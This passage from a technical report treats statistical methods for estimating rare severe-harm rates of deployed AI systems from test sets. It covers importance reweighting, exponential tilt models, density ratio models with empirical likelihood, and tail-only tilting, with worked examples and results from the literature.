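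The theory of Liu and colleagues requires the number of unscored inputs to grow as a power of the number of scored ones. Deployment can usually supply enough unscored inputs, but the method needs just as many from the test distribution, and a fixed evaluation set has a limited number of prompts. Both papers measure average errors in the ratio or in a regression, so neither shows how accurate an estimate of an extreme quantile would be.

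Weights can also share the work with a regression. The developer can fit a model g(x) of P(S > s | x) to the test cases and average its predictions over the deployment inputs. Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, add a weighted correction for the regression's mistakes. Applied to an exceedance rate, the estimate is

average of g(x) over deployment inputs + weighted average of (1{S > s} − g(x)) over test cases.

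The combined estimator provably matches or beats the best known convergence rates of both regression and reweighting. Its weakness here is that g has to be fitted to severe cases, and there may be only twenty of them.

### A test set that is half adversarial

Suppose a test set has 1,000 adversarial inputs and 1,000 ordinary ones. Twenty of the adversarial inputs and none of the ordinary ones led to severe outcomes, meaning outcomes above some fixed severity. In deployment, 1% of inputs are adversarial. The developer assumes that the distribution of severity for each type of input is the same in testing and deployment.

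| | Adversarial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test inputs | 50% | 50% |
| Share of deployment inputs | 1% | 99% |
| Weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Severe outcomes in the test set | 20 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Contribution to the estimated deployment rate | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Upper limit from the 3/n rule, as a contribution to that rate | – | about 0.003 |

The estimated rate of severe outcomes is 20 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.0002. But by the 3/n rule, the rate on ordinary inputs could be as high as 0.003, even though none of the 1,000 tested had a severe outcome. Since 99% of deployment inputs are ordinary, the overall rate could be about 0.0032, sixteen times the estimate, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary half of the test set.

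A routine calculation would not reveal this. The estimated standard error is about 0.00004, because a thousand identical zeros do not vary. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 1,020, which looks adequate but is only slightly more than the number of ordinary inputs.

The estimate of the tail quantile is just as fragile. After normalisation, each adversarial case has a weight of 0.00001, so at ε = 0.0001 up to ten of them can lie above the quantile, and the estimate is the eleventh largest severity in the test set. An ordinary case has a weight of about 0.001. One severe outcome among the ordinary inputs would raise the estimated rate from 0.0002 to about 0.0012, and if it were worse than the adversarial ones, its severity would become the estimate of the one-in-ten-thousand quantile. But even if ordinary inputs led to severe outcomes once in a thousand times, a test of 1,000 ordinary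 inputs would find none 37% of the time.

Writing more jailbreaks will not lower the upper limit for ordinary inputs. To bring that limit down to 0.0002, the developer would have to score about 15,000 ordinary inputs and find no severe outcome. An adversarial test set is efficient only if the developer has other reasons to believe that ordinary inputs are almost perfectly safe, for instance because severe harm requires the user to ask for it. That reason does not apply to accidental harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

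### How much of the input to use

In that example the developer reduced each conversation to one of two labels, which makes the weights easy to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues describe when such a reduction is valid. If the distribution of some simple variable differs between the two settings, but the rest of the input has the same distribution given that variable, the ratio for the whole input equals the ratio for that variable. For example, a developer whose test prompts are a fair sample of real prompts within each topic could weight by topic alone.

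Test prompts labelled "adversarial" are usually not a fair sample of the deployment prompts with that label, because red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, write cleverer attacks than most users do. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls covariate shift fragile for a similar reason. The assumption can hold for the full input but fail once someone replaces the input with a coarser summary, such as a classifier's output.

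The error can be tenfold in the running example, where a share 1/s of test cases and 1/s² of deployment cases are worse than s. Suppose that the text of an input determines its severity exactly, so that covariate shift holds for the text, but the developer has only a label that marks an input as risky exactly when its severity exceeds 10. Then 10% of test inputs and 1% of deployment inputs are risky, so risky test cases get a weight of 0.1. For s above 10, the weighted share of cases worse than s is 0.1/s. Setting this equal to 0.0001 gives a tail quantile of 1,000, while the true value is 100. The estimate is too high because weighting by the label accounts for risky inputs being rarer in deployment, but not for the fact that they also tend to be milder there.

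A developer therefore has to compromise on how much detail about the input to use, because more detail makes the covariate shift assumption more believable but the density ratio harder to estimate. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that no efficient method can estimate even an average under covariate shift in full generality, so every practical method restricts either the densities or how the outcome depends on the input.

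### Tilting severity as well as inputs

If the distribution of severity for a given input changes between test and deployment, the developer needs a ratio that depends on severity as well as the input. Maity and colleagues developed Exponential Tilt Reweighting Alignment (ExTRA) to estimate such a ratio for outcomes that fall into classes, and *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) also formulates it for continuous outcomes. Neither paper is about AI harm, but severity can take the place of the outcome.

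The developer first chooses tilt functions T(x, s) and posits the ratio

w_β(x, s) = exp(β·T(x, s)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of the numerator over the test distribution. No deployment severities are available to fit β, so the method works out what each β would imply for the inputs. Averaging the tilt over severity given the input yields

M_β(x) = E_P[exp(β·T(x, S)) | X = x],

which the developer can compute from a model of severity given input, fitted to the scored test cases. If the tilt is correct, the ratio of deployment to test inputs must be M_β(x)/Z(β). ExTRA picks the β for which this implied distribution of inputs best matches the real one, by maximising

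average of log M_β(x) over deployment inputs − log Z(β).

The fitted w_β then gives each test case a weight that depends on both its input and its severity, and the quantile follows as before.

In the running example, the right tilt function is log s. The tilted density is then proportional to s^(β−2), and for β below 1 the share of cases worse than s is s^−(1−β). The implied share of risky inputs is 10^−(1−β). Matching this to the observed 1% gives β = −1, and the one-in-ten-thousand quantile is then 100, the correct value. Covariate shift gave 1,000 with the same scores and labels. Both assumptions reproduce the 1% of risky inputs exactly, so the unscored data can't be used to choose between them.

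Sampling error also affects the estimate. A sample of 2,000 deployment inputs should contain about 20 risky ones, but it could easily contain as few as 11 or as many as 29. The estimated quantile would be about 60 with 11 risky inputs and about 150 with 29. A developer can reduce this error by collecting more deployment inputs, which is easy because they don't need to be scored, but more inputs won't correct an error in the tilt.

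### When the inputs do not determine the tilt

Now suppose the label is unrelated to severity. Then M_β(x) is the same for every input, and the implied distribution of inputs equals the test distribution for every β, so deployment inputs can't be used to estimate how severity has changed. In the running example, the one-in-ten-thousand quantile is 10,000 for β = 0, 100 for β = −1 and about 22 for β = −2, and all three values of β fit the inputs equally well. Software may still return an estimate. Choi includes a penalty on large coefficients in the fit, which in this case leads to β = 0, so the developer would get the test set's quantile.

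Inputs can predict severity and still not determine the tilt. Maity and colleagues give an example in which each class of outcome has its own cluster of inputs, and the clusters move between test and deployment. The deployment inputs show where the clusters are now, but not which class each one belongs to. Maity and colleagues rule out this ambiguity by assuming anchor sets, which are sets of inputs certain to belong to one class. An anchor for severe harm would be an input that always causes it. A chatbot that samples its replies at random may have few such inputs or none.

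*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder condition for yes-or-no outcomes. It splits the input into a part that enters the tilt, such as the topic, and a part that does not, such as the wording. The split assumes that, among cases with the same topic and outcome, the wording has the same distribution in deployment as in the test set. The tilt is then identifiable if both outcomes are possible for every input and the wording affects the probability of harm within enough different topics. A developer can check this condition on scored test cases, but can't check the assumption about wording.

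Choi proves that adding one term to a tilt can make it impossible to identify. In his regression model, outcomes are either positive or negative, and one input variable predicts which. If the tilt may include an interaction with that variable, two different tilts can produce the same distribution of inputs. At any input where one tilt gives a positive outcome a 90% probability, the other gives it 10%. Omitting the interaction makes the answer unique, but no number of unscored inputs could show that omitting it was correct.

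A developer might hope to avoid choosing tilt functions by letting the ratio be any smooth function of severity. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, show what that costs. Their starting point is the equation

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ η(s) p(s | x) ds,

where η is the unknown ratio for severity. The integral smooths η, so recovering η from the left-hand side amplifies noise. The best achievable error shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι measures how regular η is. At ι = 1 this is n^(−1/4), and halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Liu and Guo also assume that outcomes lie in a bounded range, which excludes the open-ended severity scales that extreme quantiles call for.

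### Gains and losses in Choi's experiments

Choi tested ExTRA on prediction sets, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time, and compared two uses of the fitted ratio. One only weights the scored cases, while the other also adjusts the outcome model, tilting its predictions toward outcomes common in deployment. Estimating a tail quantile requires only the weights, so the weights-only results are more relevant here.

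The best results came from a regression in which positive outcomes made up 22% of the source data and 75% of the target data, and the target inputs were noisier. The tilt functions were correct and the inputs were informative. Unweighted prediction sets contained the outcome 75.5% of the time. Weighting by inputs alone raised this coverage only to 81.5%, because the outcomes for a given input had also changed. ExTRA weights raised coverage to 90.4%. Tilting the predictions as well made the sets about 30% shorter, with 89.9% coverage.

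| Share of outcomes inside the 90% sets | ExTRA weights only | Weights and tilted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, informative inputs | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| Regression, weakly informative inputs | 81.9% | 73.0% |
| Regression, uninformative inputs | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| Simulated three-class problem | 92.4% | 81.4% |
| Gas sensors, batch 9 | 91.1% | 74.0% |
| Gas sensors, batch 10 | 91.3% | 83.0% |

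Coverage fell as the inputs became less informative, although it would have stayed close to 90% with the true weights. In the weakly informative setting, the tilt was still identifiable, but 8 of 30 fits got the direction of the shift in outcomes wrong. A simpler estimator, which fitted the change in inputs first and the change in outcomes second, achieved 90.4% coverage in that setting with weights alone. The inputs therefore carried enough information, but ExTRA failed to use it. With uninformative inputs, the simpler estimator failed too.

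The gas-sensor data come from real instruments that drift over time, and nobody knows whether the tilt model is right for them. In the two batches shown, weighting worked well, but tilting the predictions made the results considerably worse. On a second real dataset of crime rates in American communities, tilting had no consistent benefit, and every method fell short of 90% when the South was the target region. Choi found no way to tell from source outcomes and target inputs alone when tilting the predictions is safe.

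These experiments allow a miss rate of 10%, and rarer events leave much less room for error. According to the bound that Choi uses, coverage can fall below its target by as much as the total variation distance between the fitted and true deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. In the successful regression, that distance averaged 0.046. An error of that size is tolerable when the miss rate is 10%, but it is 460 times the one-in-ten-thousand probability that defines the tail quantile.

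## Pooling two scored samples with a density ratio model

A developer who scores some deployment cases can directly compare severities in the test and deployment samples. This removes the ambiguity in the running example, where slopes of 0, −1 and −2 all fitted an uninformative label equally well. Among 2,000 scored deployment cases, about 100 would exceed severity 20 if the slope were 0, about 5 if it were −1, and usually none if it were −2.

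None of the studies behind the methods below concerns AI systems, and most of their data are about timber, incomes, rainfall or patients.

### The model

The density ratio model applies an exponential tilt to severity alone:

log [q(s)/p(s)] = α + β·T(s),

where p and q are now the densities of severity in the test set and in deployment. The intercept α follows from the slopes, because q must integrate to 1. The baseline density p can have any shape, so the model restricts only how deployment differs from the test set.

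A tail quantile depends only on the distribution of severity, so the developer can ignore the inputs and need not assume covariate shift or label shift. The model does require the test and deployment distributions of severity to have the same support, meaning that any severity possible in one must be possible in the other.

*Bootstrap Consistency for Empirical Likelihood in Density Ratio Models* (Zhuang, Yang and Chen, 2025) traces the model to work by J. A. Anderson in 1979. *A goodness-of-fit test for logistic regression models based on case-control data* (Qin and Zhang, 1997) applies it to medical studies that sample patients and healthy people separately. The sizes of those two groups don't indicate how common the disease is, and the same is true of a developer's two samples and severe harm.

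### Fitting the tilt by logistic regression

Suppose there are n test cases and m deployment cases, N = n + m in all, with severities s₁ to s_N. The method of empirical likelihood treats the unknown test distribution as a set of probabilities p_i, one for each severity in the pooled data. Deployment cases receive probabilities too, because a severity seen in deployment could also have occurred in the test set. Under the model, the deployment distribution gives s_i the probability p_i·w_i, where w_i = exp(α + β·T(s_i)). The likelihood of the two samples is therefore

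(product of p_i over all cases) × (product of w_i over deployment cases).

Both sets of probabilities must add up to 1, which gives the constraints

Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i·w_i = 1.

The next step is to find the best p_i for given values of α and β. Using Lagrange multipliers, the solution is

p_i = 1 / (N·[1 + λ(w_i − 1)]),

where λ takes whatever value satisfies the second constraint. Now let α vary. Setting the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to α to zero gives

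λ · Σ w_i / [1 + λ(w_i − 1)] = m.

The second constraint makes the sum equal to N, so λ = m/N and p_i = 1/(n + m·w_i). Putting these probabilities back into the log likelihood leaves, apart from constants,

Σ log w_i over deployment cases − Σ log(n + m·w_i) over all cases.

This is the log likelihood of an ordinary logistic regression. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pooled case of severity s came from deployment is

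c(s) = m·w(s) / (n + m·w(s)),

and its log odds are log(m/n) + α + β·T(s). The developer can therefore label test cases 0 and deployment cases 1, regress the label on T(s) with standard software, and subtract log(m/n) from the fitted intercept to get α.

The fitted deployment distribution is

Q̂(s) = (1/m) · Σ c(s_i) · 1{s_i ≤ s},

where the sum runs over all N cases. The estimated tail quantile is the smallest s for which Q̂(s) ≥ 1 − ε. Each case, whichever sample it came from, counts as a fraction c(s_i) of a deployment case. The fractions add up to m, because a logistic regression with an intercept always predicts the right total number of cases labelled 1.

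### Twenty test cases that add up to a fifth of a deployment case

In the running example, n and m are both 2,000, the tilt function is log s and the true slope is −1. The density ratio is 2/s, so c(s) = 2/(s + 2).

| Severity s | Fraction of a deployment case, c(s) | Expected test cases above s | Expected deployment cases above s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 |
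| 10 | 0.17 | 200 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 2 | 0.002 |

To find the one-in-ten-thousand quantile, the developer starts with the most severe case in the pool and works down, adding up the fractions until they exceed 0.2, which is one ten-thousandth of 2,000. With the true slope, the expected total above severity 100 is 0.2, so the estimate should be close to 100. The estimate depends on about twenty cases, nearly all from the test set.

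The deployment sample alone would give a much cruder answer. Each of its cases has a probability of 1/2,000, or five in ten thousand, so its one-in-ten-thousand quantile is the largest severity observed, typically about 54.

Pooling gains this precision by removing most of the influence of severe deployment cases. Suppose the deployment sample contained a case of severity 500. The deployment sample alone would put the quantile at 500. In the pooled estimate, the case counts as only 0.004 of a deployment case and pulls the fitted slope slightly towards zero, which together raise the estimate from 100 to about 105. This small increase is appropriate if the ratio follows a power of s, because such a case would then be a rare accident. But if the ratio levels off at high severities, the case is the best evidence of that, and the method largely discounts it.

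### When pooling improves precision

In *Quantile and quantile-function estimations under density ratio model*, Chen and Liu prove that quantile estimates from pooled samples are asymptotically at least as precise as those from a single sample. The result covers any number of populations and any set of fixed quantile levels. It holds when the density ratio model is correct, the samples grow in fixed proportions, and the density of the outcome is continuous and positive at the quantile.

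For two samples, their variance formula can be rearranged to show where the gain comes from. The large-sample variance of Q̂(s) is

Q(s)(1 − Q(s))/m − R(s)/m².

The first term is the variance from the deployment sample alone. R(s) is the weighted residual sum of squares from regressing the indicator 1{S > s} on the tilt functions over the pooled cases, with weights c(1 − c). It can't be negative, so pooling can't increase the variance.

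The formula also shows that each additional tilt function reduces the gain or leaves it unchanged, because adding a variable to a regression never increases the remainder. If the developer included the indicator of severity above 100 as a tilt function, pooling would not improve the estimated share above 100. The model would allow that share to differ between the samples by any amount, so the developer could estimate the deployment share only from deployment cases.

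Chen and Liu show that the error in the estimated quantile is approximately the error in Q̂ at the true quantile divided by the density there. The deployment density at severity 100 is 0.000002, so overestimating the exceedance rate by 0.00001, or 10%, raises the quantile estimate by about 5. In the running example, where the true quantile is 100, the two formulas together give the estimate a standard error of about 18.

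The theorem assumes that the quantile level stays fixed as the samples grow. With 2,000 deployment cases and ε = 0.0001, the expected number of cases beyond the quantile is 0.2, so this large-sample result may not apply.

### Simulations and lumber

Chen and Liu tested the method on six gamma distributions with similar means and variances. They drew 50 observations from each, used the correct tilt functions (s and log s), and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Quantile estimates from a single sample had 1.27 to 1.66 times the variance of the pooled estimates. Pooling therefore improved each estimate about as much as adding 14 to 33 observations to its sample of 50.

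They then used a mix of gamma, normal and Weibull distributions and fitted a model with s, log(1 + s) and √s. No small set of tilt functions links these distributions exactly, so the model was wrong. The table compares the two experiments. Its first row uses variances for the correct model and mean squared errors for the wrong one, and each range covers all six populations.

| | Correct tilt functions | Wrong tilt functions |
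|---|---|---|
| Single-sample error divided by pooled error | 1.27–1.66 | 1.01–1.39 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for the 5% quantile, pooled | 90.1–93.0% | 82.3–87.9% |
| The same, single sample | 89.3–92.3% | 83.5–89.0% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for the 95% quantile, pooled | 88.7–91.7% | 88.9–95.3% |
| The same, single sample | 84.3–85.7% | 85.2–91.6% |

With the wrong tilt functions, the pooled estimates were at least as accurate as the single-sample estimates, but often only slightly better. The pooled intervals for the 5% quantile contained the true value as little as 82.3% of the time. Much of this shortfall comes from the small samples, since the single-sample intervals did about as badly. In the upper tail, which corresponds to severe harm, pooling improved coverage in both experiments. But even with the correct model, the pooled intervals for the 95% quantile contained the true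 value less often than the nominal 95% of the time.

The lumber data are stiffness and strength measurements for 98 pieces from 2007 and 282 from 2010. Pooled intervals were about 10% shorter than single-sample ones, roughly the gain from having 20% to 25% more data. Different tilt functions gave very different slopes but nearly the same quantiles. This agreement is reassuring within the range of the data, where different combinations of functions can produce almost the same curve. Beyond that range the curves can diverge, so the agreement is weak evidence about extreme quantiles.

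All the quantiles in these experiments and in the lumber study lie between the 5% and 95% levels, so the rarest events they cover are one in twenty, 500 times as common as one in ten thousand. A sample of 50 contains an average of 2.5 observations beyond a one-in-twenty quantile. A developer would need 25,000 scored deployment cases to expect as many beyond the one-in-ten-thousand quantile. *Repeated out of Sample Fusion in the Estimation of Small Tail Probabilities* (Kedem, Pan and colleagues, 2018) applies the density ratio model to much rarer events, but it pools real data with computer-generated random numbers instead of a second set of observations.

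### Choosing the tilt functions

The choice of tilt function depends on the family of distributions. *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference with estimating equations under density ratio models* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2021) lists several examples. The function s works for two exponential distributions, or two normal distributions with the same variance. The function log s works for two gamma distributions with the same scale, or two lognormal distributions with the same variance on the log scale. If the lognormal distributions have different variances on the log scale, the model also needs (log s)². For two power-law tails like those in the running example, log s is enough.

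Functions that work well for lumber can cause large errors when harm is heavy-tailed. Suppose a developer adds s itself to the model and estimates its slope as −0.001. This changes the weights below severity 100 by at most 10%, so data in that range would provide little evidence against it. At severity 10,000, it divides the weight by about 22,000. A positive slope on s is worse, because the implied deployment density then integrates to infinity if the test set has a power-law tail. Software would not detect this problem, because it sums probabilities only over the observed severities.

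As a precaution, the developer can work with the logarithm of severity from the start and convert the estimated quantile back at the end. This leaves the density ratio at each case unchanged. On the log scale, the running example becomes a pair of exponential distributions whose log density ratio is linear in log severity, and large power-law severities enter the regression as moderate numbers. Zhuang and colleagues' theory also assumes finite second moments, which log severity has in the running example but raw severity does not.

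Another approach is to start with a long list of functions and select from it using the data. *Density ratio model with data-adaptive basis function* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) describes earlier proposals to do this with the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion, which reward fit and penalise extra parameters. With 4,000 pooled cases, the Bayesian criterion favours adding a slope only if it raises twice the log likelihood by more than log 4,000, or about 8.3. Most of that likelihood comes from ordinary cases, so a function that matters only above severity 50 would rarely be selected. This is one reason to fit the tilt only above a threshold, as Fithian and Wager do.

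Keeping the whole list is safer in some ways but makes the estimates less precise. Zhang and Chen simulated six normal distributions with the same variance, drew 500 observations from each, and estimated quantiles from the 10% to the 90% level. With the single correct function, the mean squared error was 56% of the error from using one sample alone. With a list of four functions (√|s|, s, s² and log(1 + |s|)), it was 75%. The long list also performed poorly when the true tilt functions were bell-shaped curves, which it could not approximate.

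Zhang and Chen's method estimates the tilt functions from the data by smoothing each sample into a density, taking the logarithms of the density ratios, and finding the few curves that account for most of the variation among them. The method requires at least two more populations than tilt functions, so it can't work with one test sample and one deployment sample. A developer with scored deployment samples from several earlier models could try it.

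Zhang and Chen did something similar with British household incomes. They learned the functions from the surveys of 1968 to 1981 and applied them to those of 1982 to 1988, where the pooled estimates were more accurate than single-sample ones. But before the analysis, they removed the most extreme 1% of values from each tail. A study of severe harm can't remove those values, and a smoothed density ratio is least reliable in the tails.

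### Checking the fit

The developer can test a density ratio model by comparing two estimates of the same distribution, one fitted to the pooled data and the other given by the share of cases at or below each severity in a single sample. Qin and Zhang's Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type test measures the largest gap between the two curves. Bondell (2007), in *Testing goodness-of-fit in logistic case-control studies*, compares smoothed densities instead and reports greater power than earlier tests.

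Yuan and colleagues applied Qin and Zhang's test to rainfall from 52 clouds, half of them seeded with silver iodide. They chose log s as the tilt function because the measurements were highly skewed. The test gave a p-value of 0.568, which is weak support for the model because a sample of 52 would reveal only a large error in it.

Voulgaraki, Kedem and Graubard (2012), in *Semiparametric regression in testicular germ cell data*, recommend plotting the two curves against each other. They also count how often the fitted distribution falls inside the 95% confidence interval from the sample itself, and convert the count into a score between 0 and 1. With a tilt linear in the data, the score was about 0.95 for two normal distributions and about 0.33 for two Cauchy distributions, which have heavy tails. The score can therefore detect a tilt that is wrong for most of the data.

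None of these checks has much power in the extreme tail. For example, they would almost never detect a ratio that levels off above severity 50, even though this would quadruple the one-in-ten-thousand quantile. The leveling off changes the cumulative deployment distribution by at most about 0.0004, and with 2,000 cases the simplest Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 0.03.

A more useful check compares fitted and observed counts at the highest severities where the deployment sample still has cases. In the running example, the developer should expect about 20 deployment cases above severity 10, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a count of 10 or 35 would be a warning. A count near 20 would support the tilt at severity 10, but the developer would still have to extrapolate by another factor of ten to reach severity 100.

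### Adding what is known about deployment

Empirical likelihood can also include outside information as extra constraints on the probabilities p_i. For example, a developer with millions of unscored conversations may know almost exactly what share of them involve a payment tool. If the scored cases also record whether a payment tool was involved, the developer can require the fitted deployment distribution to match that share.

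Yuan and colleagues tested this idea on pairs of lognormal samples, estimating the ratio of the two means. They added a second variable, correlated with the outcome, and supplied its true mean in one population. With 200 observations in each sample, this reduced the mean squared error by 19%. When they supplied a mean 10% too low, the error was more than double that with no outside information, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 94.7% to 75.3%. Their test of the added constraint detected the mistake 63% of the time, so the method is worth using only for facts that the developer knows precisely. In their simulation, the second variable had the same relationship to the outcome in both populations, which might not hold between a test set and deployment.

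### Likelihood-ratio intervals

The usual 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It requires estimating the density at the quantile, where there are few cases. It also extends equally far in both directions, even though uncertainty about extreme harm is usually greater on the upper side.

A likelihood-ratio interval avoids both problems. For each candidate value ξ of the tail quantile, the developer maximises the empirical likelihood again with one more constraint,

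Σ p_i·w_i·1{s_i ≤ ξ} = 1 − ε,

which forces ξ to be the quantile. Twice the drop in the maximum log likelihood measures how strongly the data disagree with ξ. The 95% interval contains every ξ for which this number is at most 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2020), in *Empirical likelihood ratio test on quantiles under a density ratio model*, prove that this cut-off is correct in large samples.

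They compared the methods on samples from six normal distributions, two with 50 observations each and four with 100. They jointly estimated the 90% quantile of one distribution with 50 observations and the 95% quantile of the other. The likelihood-ratio regions contained both true values 94.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the pooled Wald regions and 80.0% for the single-sample regions. The likelihood-ratio regions were about 22% larger than the pooled Wald regions, which were smaller only because they understated the uncertainty.

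The developer can also use the bootstrap, which means resampling each sample with replacement, refitting the tilt, recomputing the quantile, and repeating this many times. Practitioners had long used this procedure with density ratio models before Zhuang and colleagues proved that it gives correct intervals for quantiles in large samples.

However, neither method's interval can extend beyond the largest severity in the pooled data. For a likelihood-ratio interval, any ξ above that severity makes the sum in the constraint equal 1 instead of the required 1 − ε. Bootstrap samples contain only observed severities. In the running example, the one-in-a-million quantile is 1,000, and about 14% of the time no case in either sample exceeds that. The whole likelihood-ratio interval then lies below the true quantile, so a nominal 95% interval can contain the true quantile at most about 86% of the time,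 even if the tilt is exactly right.

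## Reweighting only the tail of the larger sample

When a developer fits a tilt to all the scored cases, ordinary cases largely determine the slope. Logistic regression chooses the slope so that the tilt function has the same average in the fitted deployment distribution as in the deployment sample. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, proved that as the larger sample grows without limit, the smaller sample affects the slope only through this average. In his example of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active, replacing the active compounds with a single point at their average changed the slopes by much less than their standard errors.

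In the running example, the tilt function log s averages 0.5 in deployment. Cases above severity 10 contribute less than 6% of that average, and cases above 100 contribute about 0.1%. Suppose deployment matched the running example up to severity 10 but had a tail shaped like the test set's above that. The one-in-ten-thousand quantile would then be 1,000 instead of 100, but the average of log s would rise only from 0.500 to 0.505. With a very large test sample, the fitted slope would be −0.98 instead of −1, and the estimated quantile would be about 105 when the true one is 1,000. *Heavy-Tailed Density Estimation* (2022) notes that two densities can be arbitrarily close overall and still have entirely different tails.

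### Fitting the tilt above a threshold

Fithian and Wager avoid this problem by tilting only the tail. Their larger sample, which they call the background sample, plays the role of the test sample. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold t, and let π be the share of deployment cases above it.
2. For each case above t in either sample, compute the excess x = s − t and the tilt function T(x) = x/(κ + x), where κ is a positive constant.
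3. Fit the tilt to these cases by logistic regression as before, with T(x) as the predictor. Call the slope η.
4. Give each test case above t the weight exp(η·T(x)), and divide the weights by their sum.
5. Keep the deployment sample as it is below t. Above t, replace its cases with the weighted test cases, scaled so that they add up to π.

T is 0 at the threshold and 1/2 at an excess of κ, and it approaches 1 for the most extreme cases. This upper limit prevents a few enormous deployment severities from determining the slope, which could happen if the tilt function were x. It also satisfies a condition in Owen's theorem that fails if the background values have tails that are too heavy. In his example, the small sample is a single value of 1 and the background values follow a Cauchy distribution. The fitted slope falls from 0.12 with 10 background values to 0.00001 with 100,000, so adding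 background data makes the tilt disappear.

According to *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021), the limiting fit corresponds to the distribution that, of all those with the same average as the smaller sample, is closest to the larger sample's distribution in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The fitted deployment tail therefore stays as close to the test tail as the observed average of T allows.

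To read off a tail quantile, the developer multiplies two shares. For any s above t,

estimated share of deployment cases above s = π × (weighted share of the test tail above s).

The tail quantile at level ε is therefore the severity with a weighted share ε/π of the test tail above it. If π is smaller than ε, the quantile lies below the threshold and comes from the deployment sample alone. In the altered example, with t = 10, π is 0.01 and the two tails have the same shape, so η is about zero. The one-in-ten-thousand quantile is then the severity with one in a hundred of the test cases above 10 beyond it, which is 1,000, the correct value.

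A low threshold lets ordinary cases influence the slope again, while a high one leaves few deployment cases from which to estimate π and η. At t = 10, with about 20 deployment cases above the threshold, π alone has a relative standard error of about 22%. Fithian and Wager recommend using earlier instances of the same problem to learn which thresholds work, which is practical for an internet company that may run hundreds of experiments a day. *Family Learning* (2017) extends this idea to the tilt function, estimating it from data for use in later experiments. AI developers release models far less often, so they have less history to learn from. When there is no history, Fithian and Wager suggest a rule by Guillou and Hall, but it often sets the threshold too high because it uses only the smaller sample and can't account for how similar the two tails are.

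### Deriving the bounded tilt function

The formula for T comes from extreme value theory. Above a high threshold, the excesses of a heavy-tailed variable approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, the share of excesses larger than x is (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index and σ is a scale parameter.

Suppose both tails have this form with the same γ, but with scale σ in deployment and σ₀ in the test set. Dividing one density by the other and taking logarithms gives

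log ratio = log σ₀ − log σ + (1 + 1/γ)·[log(1 + γx/σ₀) − log(1 + γx/σ)].

Now suppose the scales are close, and let δ = (σ − σ₀)/σ₀ be their relative difference. To first order in δ, the difference log σ₀ − log σ is −δ, and the bracket is

δ·(γx/σ₀)/(1 + γx/σ₀) = δ·x/(σ₀/γ + x).

The log ratio is therefore approximately

−δ + δ·(1 + 1/γ)·x/(κ + x), with κ = σ₀/γ.

This is a constant plus η·T(x), where η = δ(1 + 1/γ). The error is of order δ², so the formula is most accurate when the two scales are close.

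If the test tail follows an exact power law above t, then σ₀ = γt and κ = t, and the tilt function simplifies to 1 − t/s. Fithian and Wager usually estimated κ from the background sample, using the Hill estimator for γ, but got very similar results by setting κ = t.

The generalized Pareto distribution is only a guide to the form of the tilt. The fitted tail consists of actual test cases, so it keeps features that a smooth curve would miss. For example, if many test losses equalled a payment limit of 5,000, the fitted deployment tail would also have a cluster there.

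### Results for average revenue

Fithian and Wager designed the method to estimate a mean, and their theory covers only the mean. They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples if both tails have the same index, that index is below 1, and the background sample grows fast enough. For a tail index of 0.75, the background sample's size must grow faster than the square of the smaller sample's size. They mention estimating large quantiles as another possible use but don't test it in their experiments. The test set in the running example has a tail index of exactly 1, so its mean is infinite and their theorems don't apply.

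In their main simulation, the sample from the population of interest had 1,000 values and the background sample had one million. Both populations had log-gamma distributions, in which the logarithm of each value follows a gamma distribution. Both had a tail index of 0.45, but their means were 10.9 and 6.0, respectively. The researchers compared their method with two that use only the smaller sample: Winsorization, which replaces values above a cap with the cap, and the Pareto method, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail.

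For the test on Facebook advertising revenue, they discarded users who brought in no revenue and scaled the rest so that the true mean was 1. They then repeatedly drew their two samples from about five million observations for each page layout.

| Mean squared error | Log-gamma, best threshold | Log-gamma, threshold from a rule | Facebook (millionths), best threshold | Facebook (millionths), threshold from a rule |
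|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail tilt | 0.46 | 0.59 | 15 | 69 |
| Winsorization | 0.64 | 0.90 | 74 | 80 |
| Pareto method | 0.74 | 4.88 | 70–80 | 643 |

In the simulation, the tilt did better with a threshold chosen by a rule than the other methods did with their best thresholds, the ones that gave the smallest error in the experiment. A user would not know those best thresholds in advance. An ordinary sample mean would have had an error of 9.9.

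On the Facebook data, setting the threshold at the 75th percentile reduced the error to 29 millionths, less than half the error under the Guillou–Hall rule. That corresponds to a typical error of $54 million for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, compared with $89 million for Winsorization. The background sample helped, but a method can estimate a mean well and still get the one-in-a-million quantile wrong, because such rare values may contribute little to the mean. In the simulation, squared bias made up 44% of the tilt's error with the rule-based threshold. At the best threshold the bias was downward, which would be dangerous in an estimate of harm.

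### When the tail indices differ

A bounded tilt can't change the tail index. Since T(x) approaches 1, the density ratio levels off at high severities. For large enough s, the share of deployment cases above s is a constant multiple of the share of test cases above s.

A tilt in log s does change the index. It multiplies the test density by s^β, so if the test set has tail index γ₀, the deployment index γ satisfies

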